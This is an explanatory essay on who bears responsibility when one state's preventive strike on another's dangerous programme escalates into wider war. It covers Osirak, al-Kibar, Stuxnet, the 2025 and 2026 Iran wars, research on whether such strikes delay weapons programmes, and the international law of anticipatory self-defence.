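# Who is responsible for escalation when one state attacks another's dangerous activity

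## What does it mean to be responsible for escalation?

States sometimes attack another state's project because they believe it will later become a danger. The usual targets are nuclear programmes, most recently in the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Some writers on AI policy now propose that states should be ready to do the same if a rival tries to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The attacked state may hit back, and the fighting may then grow or draw in countries that had no part in the original dispute. Lawyers, moral philosophers and strategists all ask who is responsible for this escalation, but they mean somewhat different things by the question.

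The differences are easier to see in an invented case, where a "host state" runs the feared activity and a "striking state" attacks it first.

1. The host state builds a plant to enrich uranium. Its government says that the fuel is for power stations. The striking state's government thinks that it is for bombs.
2. The striking state warns the host state that it will destroy the plant unless the work stops.
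3. The work goes on, and the striking state bombs the plant.
4. The host state retaliates with missiles against the striking state's air bases.
5. The war spreads to a third state, which had let the striking state's tanker aircraft use one of its airfields. The host state fires on a port there, and dock workers die who had nothing to do with the plant.

### Four questions in one word

Asking who is responsible for the dock workers' deaths can mean asking who caused them. The host state did, by firing missiles at the port. The striking state did too, in the ordinary sense that nobody would have fired at the port without the bombing, and so did the third state's government when it lent the airfield. One can trace the causes back as far as the firm that sold the centrifuges. Two people may agree about every event and still disagree about "the cause", because each treats some of the events as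 normal background. Nobody lists gravity among the causes of a bombing, and someone who thinks that any state may enrich uranium will tend to leave the plant off the list as well.

Moral blame requires more than a causal link. The agent must have had control over its actions and been able to foresee, at least roughly, their consequences. Suppose the striking state's leaders knew the plant was harmless and bombed it to win an election. Most people would blame them first, although their bombs never touched the port. Now suppose instead that the plant was weeks from producing a weapon that the host state's leaders had promised to use. Much of the blame shifts to the host state's leaders, although the chain of events from plant to port is unchanged. A government that knowingly chose an act can also be fully responsible for a resulting death, yet not be to blame for it if the act was right in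 the circumstances.

In the legal sense, a state is responsible if it broke a rule of international law and therefore owes reparation. The host state may have had a legal right to fire on the air bases but not on the port. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so the striking state's warning may have broken the law even before anyone was harmed.

The last question is who could still have stopped the escalation. In this story, that might be an ally that supplies the striking state's bombs and could have ended the campaign on its second day by withholding them, even though it fired nothing and perhaps broke no rule. Of the four questions, only this one is still of practical use while the war is going on.

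On the facts assumed above, the nearest cause of the deaths and the clearest legal breach lie with the host state, the heaviest blame for the same deaths may lie with the striking state, and an ally had the power to prevent them. The political philosopher David Miller draws similar distinctions in his work on suffering and deprivation in the world. According to Dzah's thesis on that work, Miller uses six factors to decide which nation must put a bad situation right: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity, community, benefit and what he calls outcome responsibility. He gives them equal weight, which seems doubtful for war, where most people would want the wrongdoer to make amends before a bystander who is merely able to help. Dzah also rejects Miller's account of how a nation can be collectively responsible for anything, and that problem applies to war too. Only a few people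 in the striking state decided to bomb, but if the state later pays reparations, the money comes from taxpayers who may have opposed the bombing or not been born when it happened.

Blaming the host state does not in itself reduce the striking state's blame, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. Suppose that each state, by a separate error, sends a missile into the port's fuel depot at the same instant, and that either missile alone would have destroyed it. Each state then destroyed the depot and is as responsible as it would have been had it acted alone. Now suppose that the depot was sturdier and that it took both missiles to destroy it. There is a reasonable case that each state is less responsible than a lone attacker would have been, though some philosophers deny that causing something comes in degrees at all. But any reduction does not depend on the other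 state's guilt, since it would be just as large if the second blow had been a bolt of lightning. What a state did, what it knew and how its act is connected to the harm determine how responsible it is.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided among the states that owe it, because the depot was worth a definite sum and its owner should not collect it twice. Treating blame as if it also had to be divided causes much confusion. When a government calls its enemy "wholly responsible" for a war, it usually hopes listeners will hear "solely responsible", but that does not follow, because another state may also be wholly responsible.

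### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict, or its spread to new targets, places or parties. The host state's missiles raise the intensity, and the attack on the port spreads the conflict. An additional bomb counts as escalation only if at least one of the parties thinks that the fighting has crossed a line. Because such lines depend on what the parties believe, one side can cross them without noticing. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation of the war.

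Deliberate escalation is the easiest kind to recognise. A state knows it is crossing a line and expects to gain by it, as Germany did in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate. That decision helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a line that matters to its opponent. In the autumn of 1950, UN forces under American command drove back the North Korean invasion of the South and advanced into North Korea. American officials had considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would, but their signals were too faint, and they did not realise that the message had not got through. Historians long thought that China intervened because UN forces approached the Yalu river,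 on the Chinese border. Later work on Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, much further south. If historians took decades to locate the line, it is at least unclear how much American officials should be blamed for missing it in October 1950.

Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

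Lin, in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), uses the same three kinds and adds catalytic escalation, in which an outsider provokes two other parties into fighting each other. The outsider might attack one of them and make it look like the other's work, which Lin thinks may be easier with computers than with bombs. Suppose the plant in the example had caught fire after anonymous sabotage, and the host state had fired its missiles at the state that had threatened it. The host state would then have been the first of the two to attack, in response to an attack the other never made.

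These distinctions matter for blame because each kind of escalation allows a different excuse. A state that escalates inadvertently can say that it did not know, which a state that escalates on purpose cannot, but it may still be blamed if it ought to have known or had been told. After an accident, blame depends on how much care was taken beforehand and on what the other side then decided to do, since the raid on Berlin was deliberate. Leaders can probably blame events beyond their control less often than they would like. According to a commentary from CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is good evidence against blaming war on stray missiles, but it has less force in cases like Korea, where Washington authorised the advance without seeing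 what it would mean in Beijing.

### Pre-emption and prevention

A pre-emptive strike aims to stop an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, while a preventive strike aims to remove a danger that it expects later. If the host state's missiles are fuelled and their crews have orders to launch in the morning, destroying them overnight is pre-emptive. Bombing the enrichment plant because it could yield a weapon in three years is preventive. The bombing in the example is preventive on any ordinary reading. Governments still tend to prefer the word "pre-emptive", because a strike against an imminent attack is far more likely to be lawful.

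How far away a danger is affects the attacking state's responsibility for escalation. If the danger is three years away, there is still time for inspections or a bargain, and for discovering that the intelligence was wrong. A state that attacks then has chosen force while it still had other options, which makes it harder to argue that the danger compelled it. Defenders of preventive strikes answer that if a state waits until the danger is imminent, the plant may be buried under a mountain or the weapon finished, and the state will then have to make a larger attack and face worse retaliation. The strength of that answer depends on how reliably anyone can predict a danger that is years away, and the attacking state is usually the judge of its own prediction.

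### Who started it?

Establishing who started the conflict cannot settle who was in the wrong, because the answer depends on a prior view about who was in the wrong. In the example, the striking state will say the conflict began with the plant, since without the plant it would have had no reason to threaten anyone. The host state will say it began with the first bomb. A neutral government might well say it began with the warning, because the threat of force turned a dispute about uranium into a dispute about war. All three can have the dates right. They disagree about which acts were legitimate, and each picks as the beginning the first act that it thinks nobody was entitled to do.

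After the five-day war between Georgia and Russia in August 2008, the European Union set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia. The mission dated the start of large-scale fighting to the night of 7 to 8 August, when Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. But it held that the shelling was the culmination of years of provocations and threats, and that it could not assign overall responsibility to one side alone. Georgia had said that it was acting to halt a Russian invasion. The mission could not substantiate a large-scale Russian incursion before 8 August, though it thought some Russian forces other than the agreed peacekeepers were already in South Ossetia.

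IIFFMCG judged the legality of each stage of the war separately and found different sides at fault at different stages. It found Georgia's shelling unlawful because, even if Georgia was answering attacks on Georgian villages, a night of rocket and heavy artillery fire on a town was neither a necessary nor a proportionate response. Russia could lawfully use proportionate force to defend its peacekeepers, but much of its campaign, which reached deep into Georgia, went far beyond defence, and Georgia acted in lawful self-defence against it. Forces from Abkhazia, the other breakaway region, attacked the upper Kodori Valley and claimed to be pre-empting an imminent Georgian operation, a claim IIFFMCG found unsubstantiated and legally invalid. It also found that all sides had broken the UN Charter even earlier by threatening force, and it faulted outside powers, including the UN Security Council,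 for failing to contain the crisis in time.

The mission was not a court, and the conflict was over territory rather than a feared weapon, so its verdicts do not transfer to a bombed enrichment plant. But investigators of such an attack could still use the mission's method, which was to assess separately the history of the conflict, the legality of each step, and the missed chances to prevent the war. This separation also gave each side some findings it could welcome. Tbilisi and Moscow both expressed selective satisfaction, according to EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009).

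### Two simple answers

People who want a rule instead of an inquiry usually choose one of two. The first-force rule holds whoever uses force first responsible for everything that follows. The striking state would be responsible for the damage to the plant, the damage to its own air bases and the deaths in the port. This gives a government a strong reason not to strike first, and it stops an attacker from denying responsibility for retaliation that any competent adviser would have predicted. But the host state could then do whatever it liked, to anyone, and the attacker would be held responsible. The rule also fits poorly with the findings on Georgia, where the side that opened the large-scale fighting was in the wrong on the first night and the other side was in the wrong within days.

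Under the own-acts rule, each state is responsible only for what its own forces do. The striking state would be responsible for the ruined plant, and the host state for the damage to the air bases and the port. The rule fits the step-by-step way lawyers judge a war, and it recognizes that the host state's leaders chose to fire. People have long disputed whether a free choice like that breaks the first attacker's connection to the harm. The rule looks weakest when the striking state's planners expected the missiles, estimated the deaths and went ahead, because it would be odd to say they had no responsibility for those deaths.

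Both rules assume that exactly one state is responsible for each death. That assumption is unnecessary if blaming one state does not reduce the other's blame. The host state could be fully responsible for the deaths caused by the missiles it fired at the port, and the striking state could also be responsible for them, to a degree that depends on what it foresaw and what else it could have done.

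## What has happened when states attacked nuclear programmes?

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. In the Second World War, British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iraq repeatedly raided Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr during the Iran–Iraq War, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991. It is hard to learn much about escalation from these attacks because the two sides were already fighting. The more useful cases are the few in which a state struck a nuclear programme outside a war, or started a war by striking one.

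### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iran had tried to destroy it the previous September, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage. The reactor was officially civilian and under safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have used it to build several bombs. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

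Iraq did not retaliate for the attack on Osirak. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, in revenge, and sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, but both showed little interest. Iraq was still fighting Iran and had few resources to spare for a second enemy. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, but they landed far from the target. The United States and its allies were already bombing Iraq by then, so those missiles are hard to count as retaliation for Osirak.

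In September 2007 Israel bombed a second reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, and wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". There was hardly any after Israel's raid. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel, and Syria did not hit back. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA learning more. The death toll is unclear.

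### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed while showing operators normal readings. Security researchers identified it in 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it had wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Journalists and former officials have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has claimed it. The worm killed nobody, but Israel assassinated several Iranian nuclear scientists in the same period.

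Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged and fired no missiles, but it may have retaliated with cyberattacks. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians over cyberattacks on US banks that began in 2011, and American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Nobody outside the Iranian government can be sure that these were reprisals for Stuxnet, because Iran was also facing heavy new sanctions at the time. If they were, even a bloodless sabotage campaign led to an attack on a company in a third state.

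### The June 2025 war

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and senior commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls Iran's missiles. According to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025), Israel called the attack "pre-emptive" because Iran was "closer than ever" to a nuclear weapon. That reason describes a preventive strike rather than a pre-emptive one. Iran said its programme was peaceful and fired ballistic missiles at Israel.

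The United States joined on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 14 of the largest American bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, at Isfahan. The next day Iran launched missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the biggest American base in the region. Iran had given notice, the Americans had moved most of their aircraft and people, and nobody died. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

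Iran's government reported more than 1,000 deaths in Iran, and about 30 people died in Israel. The fighting reached the territory of one outside state, Qatar, for one evening. Iran's attack on Al Udeid looks like a reprisal designed to end the exchange, because it matched the American strike in the number of weapons used, avoided casualties and left Washington free to stop.

### The 2026 war

The attack that began on 28 February 2026 had much wider aims. According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), Israel and the United States said they wanted to change Iran's regime as well as hit its nuclear and missile programmes. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. On the same day a missile hit an elementary school at Minab in southern Iran, and independent investigators concluded that it was American. One count was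 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported more than 170 dead.

Iran retaliated within hours, firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and targets across the Gulf. Iranian officials said that any country that let its territory be used for attacks on Iran was a legitimate target. Saudi Arabia protested that it had closed its airspace to the attackers. Iran also stopped nearly all shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

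The most detailed count of the first phase is in *Middle East Overview* (2026), published on 8 April by ACLED, an organisation that logs individual incidents of political violence. It lists more than 3,000 American and Israeli strikes across all 31 Iranian provinces. It also lists more than 660 Iranian attacks and related events in the Gulf, which killed at least 41 people. Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates the most, and Kuwait had the most casualties. Iran attacked Oman, which had kept close diplomatic contact with it, the least.

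ACLED's analysts matched some of the Iranian attacks to particular strikes on Iran. Attacks on Gulf energy sites peaked at the start of the war, again after Israel hit refineries in Tehran on 7 March, and again after Israel hit South Pars, a gas field that Iran shares with Qatar, on 18 March. Iran responded in part by striking a plant at Ras Laffan, in Qatar, which knocked out roughly 17% of Qatar's energy exports. Later in the month Israel bombed Iranian steel plants, and Iran attacked aluminium works in Bahrain and the UAE. Each time, Iran answered an Israeli strike by attacking a country that had not carried it out. The similarity of the targets suggests a deliberate policy, which makes the damage in the Gulf hard to describe as accidental.

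The threat of more such damage also seems to have held the United States back at least once. On 21 March Donald Trump gave Iran two days to reopen the strait and threatened to attack its power plants. Iran warned it would do the same to the Gulf states, and ACLED's analysts think this warning pushed Washington towards negotiations.

Other parties joined in. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon, began firing at Israel on 2 March, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon and displaced more than a million people. Iranian-backed militias in Iraq carried out over 80 drone and artillery attacks in March, and the United States responded with about 100 airstrikes. The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked Israel from 28 March. A drone damaged a British air base in Cyprus. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain also struck Iran during the war, although in early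 April ACLED described Gulf governments as reluctant to fight.

Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which began on 8 April. Several Gulf states reported Iranian attacks that morning, after a refinery on the Iranian island of Lavan was bombed. Israel denied responsibility for the bombing. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports. The truce partly held until the summer, but the energy newsletter MEES described steadily intensifying retaliatory attacks. On 7 June, for example, Iran attacked Israel in response to Israeli strikes on Beirut, and Israel fired back.

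On 17 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but it soon failed in a dispute over who controlled the strait. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships there. The next day a British minister, quoted in Hansard's *Iran Conflict* (2026), condemned Iranian attacks on Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait as "a serious escalation". In September the Houthis opened an offensive in Yemen's civil war, and in October they launched a wave of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia.

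In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump called the war "effectively over". The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* listed reasons to doubt him, including American strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island and near-daily attacks on tankers. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the first weeks. Qatar was still trying to revive talks on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

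CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that by 4 December the American blockade had turned back at least 163 ships, and Trump was saying that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, which Iran has not published. Asharq Al-Awsat inferred from Iranian officials' statements that the conditions include an end to sanctions and the blockade, compensation for damage, and guarantees against another attack (*Pezeshkian Wants a "Peaceful Solution"*, 2026).

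The death counts are rough. Estimates for Iran range from about 3,400 (the UN's humanitarian office) to 7,650 (Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway). Another rights group, HRANA, had documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April and identified 1,701 of the dead as civilians. Lebanon's health ministry counts nearly 4,400 dead, and the World Health Organization counts about 2,400 in Yemen. Israel has lost 73 people, the United States at least 23, and the six Gulf monarchies 75 in total. Using the UN's figure for Iran, about twice as many people have died outside the country as in it. However, Israel and Hezbollah, and the two sides in Yemen, had been fighting long before February 2026 and might have continued anyway.

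### Do attacks delay a weapons programme?

A state that attacks a nuclear programme usually defends the risk of war by saying that the strike removed a greater danger. The standard example is Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq never got the bomb, and admirers of the raid credit Israel.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He argued that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that French technicians and international inspectors would have hindered any attempt. He thought the raid did little to delay Iraq's weapons programme and may even have sped it up. Reiter also found that attacks on other nuclear, chemical and biological programmes had a poor record. He expected future attacks to do worse, because governments had learned from Osirak to scatter and hide their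 plants.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer went further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. She found that in 1981 Iraqi scientists were doing work that might one day have served a weapon, but no one had organised an effort to build one. After the raid, Saddam Hussein backed a secret weapons programme that relied on enriching uranium, which needed no French reactor and was easier to conceal. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. American aircraft missed parts of the programme that year because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States did not know some of the sites existed.

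Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that Saddam might have ordered a weapons programme in the 1980s anyway, and would then have had a reactor to help it along. Without one, his scientists had to start again with enrichment, and they still had not finished ten years later when the Gulf War stopped them. Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence of what Iraq did after the raid, but her evidence of what it would have done otherwise is necessarily weaker. Still, if she is right about the state of the programme in 1981, Israel destroyed a reactor but prompted Iraq to start a bomb project.

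*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), the broadest study of results, examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks made during a war between the two states were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when an attacker has the least support in international law. This makes it hard to justify a strike by both its results and the urgency of the danger.

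Kreps and Fuhrmann also warned that Iran lacked many of the conditions that had helped earlier attackers. Iraq and Syria had each depended on one main facility. Fuhrmann's chapter lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably need to destroy to set the programme back significantly.

Estimates of the damage from the June 2025 strikes ranged widely. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since rebuilding a bombed plant takes much longer than making a weapon from material that survived. Just before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to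 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. According to reports soon afterwards, highly enriched uranium was in an underground store that the bombs had not damaged.

After the June 2025 war, Iran let the IAEA into the sites that had not been bombed but kept it out of those that had. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable" under threat of attack. The IAEA could then no longer verify whether Iran was enriching uranium or what had happened to its stockpile, although it found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. The 2025 strikes therefore left governments with worse information for judging the danger in 2026.

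The 2026 war did not remove the stockpile either, at least in its first phase. ACLED's analysts wrote in April that the United States and Israel had not ended enrichment or removed the enriched uranium from Iran. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records that Iran still says it is not developing nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked again only eight months after the first war. This makes it hard to defend both wars on nuclear grounds, because the nuclear case for the second was strong only if the June strikes had delayed Iran very little, though Washington and Jerusalem also had other aims in 2026.

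### Why did some attacks lead to war?

The five cases differ in several ways that might explain the response.

| Attack | Did the attacker claim it at the time? | What else did it target? | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Nothing | None at the time |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | No | Nothing | None |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | No | Nothing | None; possible cyberattacks |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Scientists, commanders, missile forces | Missiles at Israel for twelve days; one attack on a US base |
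| Iran, from February 2026 | Yes | Supreme leader, government, armed forces, later industry | Attacks on Israel, Gulf states and shipping |

Secrecy probably helped restrain Syria. Israeli officials have said that they kept quiet so that President Bashar al-Assad would not feel forced to respond, and Assad, who had been hiding a reactor, also had reasons to say little. A government can more easily let an attack pass if its public does not know what was destroyed. But secrecy cannot explain Iraq's restraint in 1981, because Israel announced that raid and defended it publicly. Iraq's war with Iran is a better explanation. The means to retaliate also matter, and neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 could have closed a major oil-shipping strait.

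The two Iranian wars are the best comparison because the host state and the attackers were the same and only eight months separated them. In June 2025 Iran answered the American strikes with a single, announced attack on one base, but in 2026 it attacked several Gulf states within a day or so. The most obvious difference is that in 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader and said they wanted to bring down his government. A government that expects to be destroyed has little to gain from restraint. The killing may also have removed the people who could have ordered restraint, since Iranian forces were following a decentralised plan that let units fight on after losing their commanders.

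Another possible explanation for the harsher response is that Iranian leaders concluded from the June war that a mild reply had not protected them from a second attack. In that case, the first war would be part of the reason the second one spread. The sequence of events is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Research on a larger set of cases is less helpful than one might hope. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. For violent conflict, the estimated coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the link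 is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts, other researchers later reran the original data and code and got the same figures. That rules out a calculation error, but it cannot show that Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. A government that feared another state's bomb enough accepted those risks. But Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings can be true, because a concern that stops a few governments may have no visible effect on the average.

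Fuhrmann thinks that an Indian raid on Kahuta, which never happened, would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have led to war between India and Pakistan. If governments tend to call off the most dangerous strikes, the ones they carry out will look safer than strikes in general. The quiet aftermaths of Osirak and al-Kibar may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if a state attacked a well-armed rival. The 16 attacks in Kreps and Fuhrmann's study also provide less evidence than 16 separate cases would, because several belong to the same wars and share the same attackers and targets.

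There have been too few cases to give a meaningful probability that the next strike will start a regional war. Past cases show that an attacked state may do nothing, or may attack half a dozen countries and close a major shipping lane. While Barack Obama was president, Fuhrmann had already warned that American officials considering bombing Iran must reckon with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

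## When does international law permit the first strike?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or political independence, with two exceptions. The belief that a weapons programme will become dangerous later is not one of them. The first exception is force that the Security Council authorises. The Council may act against a threat to the peace before anyone has attacked, so it could lawfully authorise a strike on a plant that was years away from producing a bomb. But nine of its fifteen members must agree, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. The second exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", and requires it to report its actions to the Council immediately.

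The Council authorised none of the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran compared in the last section's table, so the legal debate over them is almost entirely about self-defence. A state defending itself must also meet two conditions of customary law, the rules formed by what states do because they believe the law requires it. Force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful means have failed or have no reasonable prospect of working, and proportionate, meaning no greater than needed to stop the attack.

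Lawyers usually trace the requirement of necessity to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed the ship. In 1842 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Few preventive strikes could pass that test, because a government that spends months planning a raid has time to deliberate.

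### How long must a state wait?

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at Reading, distinguishes the main positions in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026). On the strictest reading of Article 51, which many states in the Global South hold, a state may use force only once an armed attack has happened. Other states, including the United States, accept "anticipatory" self-defence against an imminent attack. Lawyers who accept it disagree about what "imminent" means. Some mean that the attack is about to happen. Others mean that the enemy intends to attack and is able to, and that the defender is at its "last window of opportunity" to prevent the attack, even if it is some way off.

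The American lawyer Michael Schmitt did much to develop the last-window reading. He proposed a version in 2003 and applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). In his version, a state may strike first only if the enemy has the capability to attack, the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and the defender must act now or lose the chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is not met, the strike is preventive, and Schmitt agrees with nearly everyone else that a preventive strike is unlawful without the Council's approval.

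In the five-step example, the host state does not use or threaten force merely by building the enrichment plant, though it may break a non-proliferation treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, declined to rule that even possessing nuclear weapons was in itself an unlawful threat. The striking state's warning is lawful only if the bombing it threatens would be lawful, which depends on facts the example leaves open.

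| Situation when the bombs fall | Only after an attack | Also if an attack is about to happen | Also at the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant is three years from a weapon and nobody has decided to use one | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The leaders are committed to attacking, and the nearly finished weapon is about to go under a mountain | Unlawful | Unlawful | Possibly lawful |
| The missiles are fuelled and the crews have orders to launch in the morning | Unlawful | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |

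Whether the bombing was lawful also affects the legality of the later steps. A state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence, so if the bombing was lawful, the host state could not lawfully fire on the air bases in reply. If the bombing was unlawful, it was itself an armed attack. Whether the host state could lawfully fire on the port also depends on the third state's conduct and how the port was used.

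### The verdict on Osirak

The clearest official judgment on a strike against a nuclear programme is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted unanimously twelve days after Israel bombed Osirak. The Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat or threaten such attacks, and affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. It also said that the raid could "at any time explode the situation in the area", faulting Israel for risking a wider war even though Iraq never retaliated.

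The resolution also held that Iraq was "entitled to appropriate redress" for the damage, for which Israel had acknowledged responsibility. It did not set an amount or create a body to award one, so it recognized Iraq's right to redress mainly in principle.

The United States voted for the resolution. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the United States held that nobody had shown that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the ability to destroy another state does not by itself justify force against the state that has it.

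Osirak is an imperfect precedent for Iran. The UN Security Council noted in 1981 that Iraq had accepted international safeguards and that inspectors were satisfied with them. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The breach makes Iran's programme more suspicious than Iraq's was, but it is not the armed attack that self-defence requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the Dutch military lawyer Terry Gill concludes that states have not acquired a right of "forcible counterproliferation", meaning a right to bomb a programme because of the weapons it may produce.

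### Was an Iranian attack imminent?

In a letter to the Security Council on 17 June 2025, Israel claimed an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's weapons programmes. Just Security pointed out that the letter did not expressly invoke self-defence. Schmitt thought Israel had a respectable argument under the last-window test. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and he argued that the side making such threats should bear the risk that its enemy takes them seriously. Iran could move a finished bomb underground, beyond the reach of an attack, so he was willing to take into account a capability Iran was likely to acquire soon. He also thought a state should have more leeway when a mistake could be fatal to it.

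Schmitt thought the opposite conclusion was also arguable, mainly because this might not have been Israel's last window of opportunity to act. The United States and Iran had scheduled another round of talks for 15 June. Israel's ambassador in Washington said that Iran had no intention of giving up its programme, but Israel has not published the intelligence needed to check this claim.

Most of the lawyers who responded were less sympathetic. Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, called the attack "almost certainly illegal". Gill warned that if a possible attack at some unknown date is enough to justify force, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war. In *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025), Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame takes the strict view that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful unless the UN Security Council approves them. Federica D'Alessandra of the International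 Bar Association accepts anticipatory self-defence in principle but puts the burden of proving imminence on the attacking state.

Israel's case seems to me weakest on commitment, rather than timing. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. It is hard to see how Iran could have irrevocably committed itself to using a bomb it had not decided to build.

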